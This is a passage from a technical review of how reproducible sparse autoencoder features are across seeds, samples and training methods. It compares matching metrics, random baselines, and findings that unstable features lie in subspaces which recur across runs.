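| DINOv2: TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.442 | 0.576 |
| DINOv2: AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.462 |
| DINOv2: iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.449 |
| DINOv2: iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.451 | 0.494 |

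The synthetic rows use 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. The true coefficients have both signs, which puts TopK at a disadvantage because it would need 8,192 atoms to represent them all. The large gain from AbsTopK on these rows is partly due to how the data were generated.

The AbsTopK row for synthetic data shows most clearly that an encoder can cause disagreement. The dictionaries nearly agree, and OMP finds nearly the same supports from both, but the encoders share only about 26 of 40 features per input.

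On real activations, by contrast, the encoders agree more than OMP does in every row. Nelson and colleagues infer that a stable dictionary need not be well-conditioned, because if it had to be, OMP should do at least as well as the encoders. Another possible reason is that OMP picks features one at a time, so a small difference between two dictionaries can change an early pick and everything after it, whereas a one-pass encoder does not pick features in sequence. Two encoders can also agree with each other even when the code they produce is poor.

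With AbsTopK on Pythia, about 9 of the 40 features differ between runs, but the code error is only 0.21. The squared difference is therefore about 4% of the squared length of a code, so most of the features that differ must have small coefficients. This matters little for an explanation based on the strongest few features, but it matters more for a label based on every input where a feature fires.

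The penalty on $R$ had mixed effects. On Pythia it lowered $R$ from 0.183 to 0.114 and made the OMP codes more similar, but the encoders' overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526. So the improvement over TopK on Pythia comes from allowing negative coefficients, not from better conditioning. On DINOv2 the penalty raised the encoders' overlap by 0.06.

Results on synthetic and real data differ most for the multistep encoder. On synthetic data, it makes two runs almost identical. On Pythia, it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four encoders, but its overlap of 0.375 is below even that of TopK, and its atoms agree least between runs. Agreement also drops on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations have no unique 40-sparse code and a more flexible encoder finds more of the alternatives. The experiment doesn't distinguish between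 these explanations.

A harder synthetic test, in which the true atoms form clusters of similar directions, shows another limit of $R$. The multistep encoder raised the overlap from 0.497 to 0.873, while $R$ rose from 0.095 to 0.230, the worst $R$ in the study. If the true atoms are similar to one another, a low $R$ can mean that the SAE has learned directions that differ from them.

More agreement did not clearly make the SAEs more useful. On SAEBench, accuracy in detecting known concepts was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four. TopK was best at removing spurious correlations, scoring 0.381, compared with 0.348 for iSAE and 0.293 for iSAE-ME.

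### The encoder as a source of disagreement

The amortisation gap is how much worse an encoder's code is than the best code for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and training goes well enough. One linear layer followed by a nonlinearity is not flexible enough in general. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves, with a rank argument much like the one against reachability, that such an encoder must leave a gap even where the sparse coding problem is solvable.

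Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the effect of the gap. They generated activations from known atoms with non-negative coefficients, trained SAEs, froze the dictionaries, and then used an iterative solver to find a new code for each input. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 atoms, whose average cosine with the true atoms was 0.98, the correlation between learned and true coefficients rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With three times as many atoms, the average cosine was only 0.23 and the correlation stayed at 0.05, so the solver helped only when the dictionary was already good.

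On activations from the vision model CLIP, Choi and colleagues compared runs with 12,288 atoms and about 128 active features. They measured code agreement by the correlation between the coefficients of matched atoms:

| SAE | Atom cosine | Coefficient correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.499 |
| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.276 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.588 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 |

MP-SAE and iSAE have almost the same agreement between atoms, but iSAE's coefficients agree twice as well. Comparing only the dictionaries would miss this difference. The iSAE result also independently confirms that the method improves on TopK in agreement, though its best single feature was much worse at identifying image classes (0.24 compared with 0.46).

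ConSDL, the method Choi and colleagues propose, has no encoder. During training it solves an $\ell_1$-penalised problem for every input, refits the selected coefficients without the penalty, and discourages similar atoms from firing together. Removing the encoder was not enough to make runs agree. On Pythia-160M, a version without the last two steps had an average atom cosine of only 0.29 between runs, and adding the refitting step raised it to 0.84. Training took about ten times as long per token as for TopK.

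More elaborate inference thus reduced agreement for iSAE-ME and increased it for ConSDL. This may be because the multistep encoder has its own learned weights, which can differ between runs even when the atoms match, whereas ConSDL computes its codes from the dictionary and the input by a fixed procedure. *Aligned Training* (2026) provides some support for this. It keeps a one-pass encoder but requires the inner product between each encoder row and its atom to equal 1, which leaves the encoder less freedom. For SAEs with about 65,000 atoms on Gemma 2 2B, this constraint made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training.

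## Retraining with new random seeds and new data

Retraining an SAE is the most common check on its features because it needs no ground truth. A researcher trains the SAE again with a new random seed, pairs the atoms of the two dictionaries and scores how similar the paired atoms are. Published results range from 30% of features shared between runs to an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between matched atoms, partly because studies score agreement differently.

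### A matching worked by hand

Suppose each run has learned three atoms. In run A, $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie in a plane at 0° and 40°. In run B, $b_1$ and $b_2$ lie in the same plane at 20° and −50°. The remaining atoms $a_3$ and $b_3$ are perpendicular to this plane and 60° apart. The cosines are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

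Best-match pairing matches every atom of A to its nearest neighbour in B. Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ match to $b_1$, nothing matches to $b_2$, and the average cosine is 0.79. Starting from B instead gives an average of 0.69, so the score depends on which run comes first.

One-to-one pairing gives each atom only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total. If $a_1$ is paired with its nearest neighbour $b_1$, then $a_2$ must be paired with $b_2$, and the total is 1.44. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 2.08, the highest of the six possible totals and an average of 0.69. At a threshold of 0.7, best-match pairing counts two of A's three atoms as shared, while one-to-one pairing counts one.

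The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying them all, in time that grows with the cube of the number of atoms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the published version of *Position*, matching 65,536 atoms took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

The choice of matching method often matters little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most atoms had the same partner under both methods, and the share of features common to two runs hardly changed. The choice matters more when a dictionary contains near-copies of the same atom. On DINOv2, Choi and colleagues report two agreement scores for each kind of SAE. The scores are 0.90 and 0.88 for TopK, which has 3 duplicate atoms, and 0.87 and 0.69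 for MP-SAE, which has 352. We would expect the larger gap for MP-SAE if only one of the scores lets duplicates share a partner.

The average cosine and the share of features that pass a threshold can also give different impressions of the same dictionaries. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.4, the average is 0.7 and half the features pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair has a cosine of 0.69, the average is almost the same but no feature passes.

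Paulo and Belrose match the encoder rows and the atoms separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They chose this rule after seeing that the cosines formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. Song and colleagues provide some evidence that a cosine threshold also separates pairs with similar meanings from pairs with different ones. They had a language model describe both features of a pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for the lowest group, though each average is based on only 20 pairs.

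Features can also be matched by their coefficients. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) correlates the coefficients of every pair of features over a set of inputs, then applies the same one-to-one pairing. The result can differ from matching by atoms. In the earlier example of a parent and a child feature, rotating the child's atom by 45 degrees changes none of the child's coefficients, so the correlation is 1 while the cosine is 0.71. Correlations also reflect differences between the encoders, which Nelson and colleagues score separately from the atoms.

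### From 30% shared to an average of 0.82

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. By the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Song and colleagues average the absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

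$$\frac1m \max_\pi \sum_{j=1}^m |\cos(d_j, d'_{\pi(j)})|.$$

On the earlier synthetic problem, where TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true atoms, the score between runs converged to a similar value. On language models, after 500 million tokens, the scores between runs were:

| SAE | Pythia-160M, 16,384 atoms | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
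| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU with an $\ell_1$ penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The average of 0.82 and the share of 42% are closer than they look. In one pair of TopK dictionaries on Pythia, Song and colleagues found that 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Given the average of 0.82, this implies that at least half of all pairs had a cosine above 0.7. The strict rule would count fewer pairs because it also tests the encoder.

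We can also convert Paulo and Belrose's result to an average similarity. In their Pythia dictionaries, the average was 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 for the rest. At least 42% of features had the same partner in both matchings, so the overall average must lie between 0.49 and 0.72. The difference in scoring therefore explains part of the gap, but Song and colleagues' dictionaries agree better on either scale.

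Dictionary size probably explains some of the remainder. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added atoms, and their dictionary for Pythia was twice as large as the one Song and colleagues used. Song and colleagues also used the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to, instead of a feedforward output.

Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at larger $k$, meaning lower sparsity. For each kind of SAE, Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest agreement, so their scores are best cases. For TopK on Pythia, that setting was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried.

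Training length, measured in tokens, cannot explain the gap. Agreement rose with longer training in both studies, yet Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens and found less agreement. No experiment has varied the differences between the two setups one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

The two studies also differ on which SAEs are more stable. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty than for TopK, even at equal sparsity. They also cite work by Braun and co-authors in which smaller ReLU SAEs shared over 90% of their features. Song and colleagues found the standard ReLU SAE to be the least stable on both models. Many of its features on Pythia rarely or never fired, and the most common cosine between matched atoms was close to zero, which lowers the average. On DINOv2, Choi and colleagues also found TopK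 more stable than ReLU, at 0.88 compared with 0.75 on the lower of their two scores. No ranking seems to hold across models, sizes and training recipes.

Song and colleagues also suggest using agreement to choose $k$. In a synthetic test, recovery of the true atoms was best when $k$ equalled the true value of 8. But that test had eight active features in eight dimensions, which is too many for an overcomplete dictionary to determine its codes. Song and colleagues also warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean $k$ is too small.

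### What chance alone would score

A cosine of 0.6 means something different in 8 dimensions than in 768. Take a random direction and look for its nearest neighbour among randomly drawn atoms, ignoring signs. The expected cosine is about:

| Dimensions | Atoms to choose from | Cosine with the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.68 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.15 |

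These are null baselines for best-match pairing. One-to-one pairing gives slightly lower ones, roughly 0.6 in the first row.

The baselines change how we should read Song and colleagues' synthetic results. Their matched test used 16 atoms in eight dimensions. At that size, the TopK score of 0.97 is far above chance, but the standard SAE's score of 0.63 is barely above it. Another test used 80 learned atoms in 20 dimensions to represent 800 true features. The learned atoms had an average cosine of 0.74 with the true ones and 0.62 with those of another run, but a random dictionary would have scored almost as well on both. On Pythia, however, the baseline is only about 0.15, so a score of 0.82 reflects real agreement. An advantage of using a threshold of 0.7 is that random dictionaries would have practically no matches above it in 768 dimensions.

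*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports every stability score next to a random-dictionary baseline for the same measure. When SAEs were trained briefly on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look converged while the similarity between atoms from different runs was still within 1.5% of the random level. Deciding when to stop from reconstruction loss alone could therefore leave dictionaries about as similar as random ones. Longer training raised the agreement between atoms, but agreement in firing and in effects on the model lagged behind.

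Reconstruction needs its own baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface and compares them with SAEs that have fixed, random atoms. On one collection of vectors, AlphaEarth, the random dictionary explained 78% of the variance using 16 of its 1,024 atoms per input, while the first 16 principal components explained 70%. A new training seed changed the variance explained by a trained SAE by less than one percentage point. On a second collection, Tessera, the random atoms explained only 54% and the trained SAEs about 92%. The amount of reconstruction that requires learning therefore varies a great deal between datasets.

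Uniformly random directions are sometimes too weak a baseline. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) identifies a problem with cosines when the activations have a large, unsubtracted mean. Suppose every atom is the sum of a shared mean of length 2 and its own part of length 1, with the mean and all these parts perpendicular to each other. Any two atoms then have a cosine of 0.8, even though their own parts are unrelated. Uniformly random directions would give a baseline near zero, which would not reveal that the high cosine comes from the shared mean. Rotating one dictionary at random while leaving the mean in place would give the correct baseline of 0.8.

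Error bars for comparisons between several runs also need to account for pairs that share a run. Nine runs form 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* treats the pairs as dependent. If the pairs differed only because some runs agree better than others across all their pairs, treating all 36 as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.8.

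### New seeds, new samples and the order of the data

"Training again" can mean several things, and each of them tests a different source of disagreement.

| What changes | What the two runs share | What disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Sample and data order | Rival minima, unfinished optimisation |
| Data order | Sample and initial weights | Sensitivity of the training path from one starting point |
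| Sample | Initial weights | Estimation error, and any change of minimum it causes |
| All three | Only the training recipe | All of the above |

Retraining with a new seed on the same sample cannot reveal estimation error. In the earlier example of two features that usually fire together, 10,000 inputs gave each atom a cosine of 0.91 with its population value. Matching atoms from two runs on separate samples of this size would have a cosine of about $0.91^2 = 0.83$, while those from two converged runs on the same sample would have a cosine of 1 despite the error.

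*Ablating Archetypes* points out that studies differ in what they vary between training runs. Some, such as Paulo and Belrose's, change the initial weights and keep the batches in the same order. The work that introduced archetypal SAEs changed the batch order but started every archetypal dictionary from the same atoms. An archetypal SAE builds each atom as a weighted average of cluster centres in the data, and the clustering algorithm always returned the same centres. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random atoms.

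Public SAEs can also share a random seed without their users noticing. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of GemmaScope that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. They suggest that an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this shared seed.

In a large training run, most features probably fire often enough that sampling error causes little of the disagreement between runs. Suppose the squared length of the residual is 40 times that of the feature's own contribution, which is pessimistic for $k = 20$. If the codes are fixed and features overlap little, an atom's squared error is about $40/n$ after $n$ firings. On Pythia, Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.74 for features that fire between 2.4 and 54 times per million tokens. Even the rarest of these fired about 1,200 times in 500 million tokens, so estimation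 error alone would leave a cosine of 0.97 between independent samples. Features that often fire with others need more examples, but multiple minima and slow optimisation more likely explain most of this disagreement.

Agreement rose with firing rate, from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most frequent. Slow learning of rare features would produce this pattern.

Training on a new dataset changes both the sample and the population it is drawn from. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on two large text collections, the Pile and Dolma. Agreement was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower between runs on different collections than between runs on the same one. Without also comparing runs on separate samples from one collection, we can't tell how much of this drop comes from the change in population rather than the change in sample.

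### Agreement and the amount of data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, and also report how often the encoder and decoder matchings merely choose the same partner. For Gemma 2 2B the results were:

| SAE | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared by the strict rule |
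|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million. Several tests of usefulness, such as finding a known concept in a single feature, did not improve steadily with more data. An SAE trained on this little data may therefore be good enough for a task that uses the whole dictionary, but a claim about one of its features is much less likely to hold after further training.

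The ReLU rows also look more stable than the BatchTopK rows, in line with Paulo and Belrose, but the two kinds of SAE may differ greatly in sparsity. With the weakest penalties, Ghosh and colleagues' smaller ReLU SAEs used about 800 to 1,400 features per token, while the BatchTopK SAEs used 80 or 160.

The number of distinct examples probably does not explain the low figure of 2.2%. At the pessimistic noise level above, estimation error would push an atom's cosine with its population value below 0.7 only if the feature had fired fewer than about 40 times. Even in a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 atoms and $k = 80$, a feature fires about 6,000 times on average in 5 million tokens.

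The number of training steps is a more plausible cause. Ghosh and colleagues describe the steps as fixed across budgets, but they used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. Five million activations fill about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. Unless the small runs used much smaller batches, they had far fewer updates. Repeating the 5 million activations until both runs have made the same number of updates would separate the effect of training steps from the effect of more data.

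The small and large runs also appear to have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them both features have the same position in their dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started independently. A shared start could explain why so many features have the same partner in both matchings even when the cosines are low. In one of these pairs the similarity is below 0.2, and one feature is described as "the word *average*" in a statistical context and the other as mathematical formatting. A second run on 500 million tokens with a new seed would show how much agreement the full budget allows.

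Ghosh and colleagues also prove when more data must lead to agreement. One SAE trains on all $N$ activations and the other on a fixed random fraction of them. As $N$ grows, the distance between their matched dictionaries goes to zero if:

- both runs aim at the same population loss;
- the average loss on each sample converges uniformly to it;
- training gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable loss on the sample;
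- every minimiser of the population loss has the same features, apart from their order, and clearly different features have a clearly higher loss.

The last condition is identifiability, so the theorem assumes what retraining is often meant to test. The theorem also explains why the smaller sample has to be random. Ghosh and colleagues tried selecting activations that were as far apart as possible. At 5 million tokens, this raised the average length of the activations by 29%, which changes the population loss, so there is no longer reason to expect the two dictionaries to converge to each other.

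### Preferences built into the training method

Some methods raise agreement between runs by restricting in advance which dictionaries they can return. In the extreme case, we could draw the atoms at random once and never train them. Every run would then return the same dictionary, which would explain 78% of the variance on AlphaEarth even though the data had no influence on the atoms. High agreement is therefore evidence about the data only to the extent that the method could have returned a different dictionary.

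Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE is a milder case. Training repeatedly picks a random cut-off $\ell$ and reconstructs the activation from the first $\ell$ atoms alone, so the most useful features move to the front. A Matryoshka SAE does the same with a handful of fixed or random cut-offs. On synthetic data with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE did clearly better than an ordinary TopK SAE:

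| SAE | Cosine between runs | Cosine with the true atoms |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The TopK SAEs' features matched each other more closely than they matched the true features. Agreement between runs is therefore not, in general, a lower bound on recovery, although Song and colleagues had described it as a practical one. The ordered SAE's advantage may also depend on the data, where some features were much more common than others and so had a natural order.

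Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the ordered loss recovers the true atoms and codes exactly whenever the spark condition holds, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose an activation is the sum of two atoms with a cosine of 0.5, each with coefficient 1, and the cut-off is equally likely to come after one atom or after two. With the true code, the squared error is 1 after one atom and 0 after two, an average of 0.5. If we raise the first coefficient to 1.25, the errors become 0.8125 and 0.0625, and the average falls to 0.44. The distorted code has a lower loss because the larger first coefficient partly makes up for the second atom when the cut-off excludes it. An overcomplete dictionary must have some atoms that are not orthogonal, though the distortion is small when their cosines are small.

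On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 atoms, the ordered SAE's early features agreed better between runs than those of the Matryoshka SAE with random cut-offs, but its average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. On Pythia-70M, two ordered SAEs that started from the same seed but trained on different text collections had an average cosine of about 0.8 and almost identical feature order. This agreement may be misleading, because Wang and colleagues suspect that the later features had barely moved from their starting values. They also compared each trained dictionary with its own starting point, which is a simple way to detect this problem.

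*Aligned Training* imposes a preference that is easier to justify. It fixes the inner product $w^\top d$ of each feature's encoder row $w$ and atom $d$ at 1. If a feature fires alone, the activation is $zd$ and the encoder computes $z\,w^\top d$ (leaving aside the offset), so exact reconstruction requires $w^\top d = 1$. Ordinary training leaves the inner product free, and in many SAEs a large group of features has values near zero. Fixing it removes some solutions that would badly reconstruct inputs where a feature fires alone, but does not favour any particular direction for the atom.

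Some of the gain in agreement may still come from having fewer features that never fire. The constraint reduces these from about 20% in one ReLU SAE with 4,096 features to almost none. A feature that has stopped firing receives no further updates and keeps whatever direction it had. If 20% of features match only at the chance level of 0.15 and the others match at 0.8, the average is 0.67. Getting the inactive features to fire could therefore raise the average to 0.8 without making any other feature more reproducible. Scoring only the features that fire in both runs would separate this effect from an improvement in the other features' reproducibility.

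## Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

The average similarity between two dictionaries is a poor guide to whether a particular feature would return in another run. Finding out requires many runs and a count of how often each feature returns. When a feature doesn't return, the new dictionary may lack anything like it, or it may have different atoms that span the same subspace. If the subspace returns but the atoms don't, the data may determine only the subspace.

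### How often one feature returns

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms and $k = 64$ on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. All runs used the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They chose one run as the anchor and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other $N = 95$ runs contained an atom whose cosine similarity to that feature was at least 0.7.

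The reappearance probability $q_j$ is the chance that a new run contains such a match for feature $j$. Given the anchor's atom, each independently seeded run either has a match or doesn't, so the number of matches $X_j$ follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate is

$$\hat q_j = \frac{X_j}{N}.$$

If feature $j$ reappears in a run with probability $q_j$, the fraction of $N$ comparison runs in which it has a match has a standard error of $\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)/N}$. This is at most about 0.05 with 95 runs but can reach 0.35 with two. A feature with no match in 95 runs could still have a reappearance probability of up to 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

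The average was about 0.75, but most features lie at one of two extremes. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returns in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. By this rule, 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% unstable. The remaining 38% fall in between and must average about 0.6.

These shares vary with the model and the training method. In SAEs of the same size, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 at layer 7 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. A ReLU SAE with an $\ell_1$ penalty and about 62 active features had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE at $k = 64$. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

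Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found an even larger effect of the training method. In TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, fewer than 10% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights raised this share to about 50%, counting only features that remained active. The penalty also deactivated most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features active at $k = 40$, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from the smaller effective size. A feature's reappearance probability therefore depends on the training method, which should be reported with it.

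### Stable and unstable features compared

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, chosen at random from each group. At the average rates, the unstable group accounted for 1.6 times as many firings. Removing it still barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly affected GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable group did much more damage. The comparison controls for how often features fire but not for how strongly, and stable features more often have very large coefficients.

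Unstable features also tend to respond to parts of words, while stable ones more often respond to phrases. When a language model described the features, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar constructions.

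This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that about 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 have no counterpart in another run. But Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples, not just the top-ranked features. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that more important features were slightly more reproducible, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. The exceptions to this trend are mostly the few features that together rebuild the dominant direction and cancel each other elsewhere.

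The measured importance of these features depends on the kind of intervention. Setting a coefficient to zero breaks the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan replaced each non-zero coefficient with another non-zero value of the same feature, 83% of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had a counterpart, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. They also used a simpler remedy that needs no retraining, excluding every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was at least 0.01. Of the 50 most important remaining features, 77.5% to 96% recurred, depending on the model.

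Unstable directions may still help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, initialised a new SAE with the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but during this training some atoms moved to directions with lower reappearance probabilities, apparently because doing so reduced the reconstruction loss.

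### Subspaces that return

A feature that occupies a plane shows how this can happen. Suppose its activations are spread evenly around a circle, and the loss contains an $\ell_1$ penalty. Two perpendicular atoms can already reconstruct every point, but Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the plane lowers the loss further. Training therefore tends to place many atoms around the circle. If $n$ atoms are evenly spaced, turning all of them by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so separate runs can return different atoms that span the same plane. (The proof covers the $\ell_1$ penalty but not TopK.)

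Dalili and Mahdavi also analyse an SAE that treats each feature as a subspace, assigning it a block of several atoms and limiting the number of active blocks. If the data contain only one feature, spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, and the penalty is nonzero but not too strong, every global minimum uses a single block for almost all inputs, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. The subspace is therefore uniquely determined in this case, but the result doesn't yet cover several features active at once.

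Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such subspaces in GPT-2. They first measured the effective rank of sets of atoms, defined from the singular values $\sigma_i$ as

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i\Big), \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_l \sigma_l}.$$

If $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $r$. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable features and 80% to 81% for stable ones. For 768 random directions in the same space, it is about 81%. Unstable features are thus more concentrated than stable ones, but they still occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two-dimensional plane of a circular feature.

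To test whether this region recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues took the leading $r$ singular directions of the unstable atoms in one run and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable atoms lies in their span. The share was close to what the other run's own leading directions capture. However, any fixed subspace with 450 of 768 dimensions contains 59% of the squared length of a random vector on average, so part of a high share is expected by chance. They compare the overlap with a random baseline for synthetic data but not for GPT-2.

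In another, more convincing test, they trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their atoms in one run, then applied it to another run. It did almost as well there, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable. Unstable atoms therefore tend to lie in similar parts of the space in each run, although this doesn't show that their exact span recurs.

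The usual measure of overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of their principal angles, which is 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. For random subspaces of dimensions $a \ge b$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the squared cosines add up to $ab/d$ on average. Dividing by the $b$ angles gives an expected overlap of $a/d$. Delisle and Tan report this baseline for groups of features aligned with the dominant direction:

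| Model | Dimensions | Features in the group | Overlap between runs | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 455 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 713 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 141 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

GPT-2 has the highest overlap but provides the weakest evidence, because most of that overlap would be expected by chance. In Qwen, the overlap is about nine times the random value but still far from 1.

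A low overlap can also come from grouping the wrong features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tests the measure on cases with known answers, using SAEs trained on a model that predicts protein structures. Rotating the basis of a subspace correctly gave an overlap of 1.00. A group of features for the 20 amino acids had an overlap of 0.85 when the features were paired by their atoms, but 0.36 when paired by where they fired. A group found by its firing pattern could therefore have an overlap of 0.4 and still be as reproducible as the amino acid group.

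### Twenty features in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to show how a subspace can recur without its atoms:

1. Choose 80 general directions in 32 dimensions, and 20 more that all lie in one plane.
2. Generate each activation by adding up eight of the 100 directions, each with coefficient 1.
3. Train TopK SAEs with $k = 8$ from several seeds.
4. Match each true feature to a learned atom, and compare the atoms between runs.

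The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly. The 20 features in the plane reappeared with probability of about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. However, the atoms learned for the plane spanned similar subspaces in different runs, with similarity well above the random baseline.

Individual features are unstable because features in the same plane can substitute for each other. If eight directions are chosen uniformly at random, half of all activations contain at least two of the plane's features. Their sum is a vector in the plane, and many other pairs of atoms in the plane can produce it with the same number of coefficients.

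Yet these data contain enough information to determine the 20 atoms. About 34% of activations contain exactly one of them, so once we know the general features, we can subtract them to leave that atom by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues use this fact in a diagnostic that selects activations on which exactly one unstable learned feature fires, subtracts the contributions of the stable features, and clusters what remains. The cluster centres were much closer to the true atoms than the learned atoms had been. The instability in this model is therefore largely a failure of training, or of the one-pass encoder, rather than a limit set by the data. The data would set such a limit only if the plane's features always fired together, with varying coefficients.

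Rotation within the plane also can't explain the low reappearance probability. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees, so an atom at a random angle in the plane matches a given one with probability 0.25. If another run had 20 such atoms, at least one would match 99.7% of the time. The observed reappearance probability is only about 0.25, which suggests that most of the learned atoms lie partly outside the plane, perhaps because they have absorbed pieces of the general features.

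In larger subspaces, rotation could explain a low value, because the chance that one random atom matches is 0.8% in ten dimensions and less than one in ten million in fifty dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues present their model as a possible mechanism and don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

### Predicting recurrence from a single run

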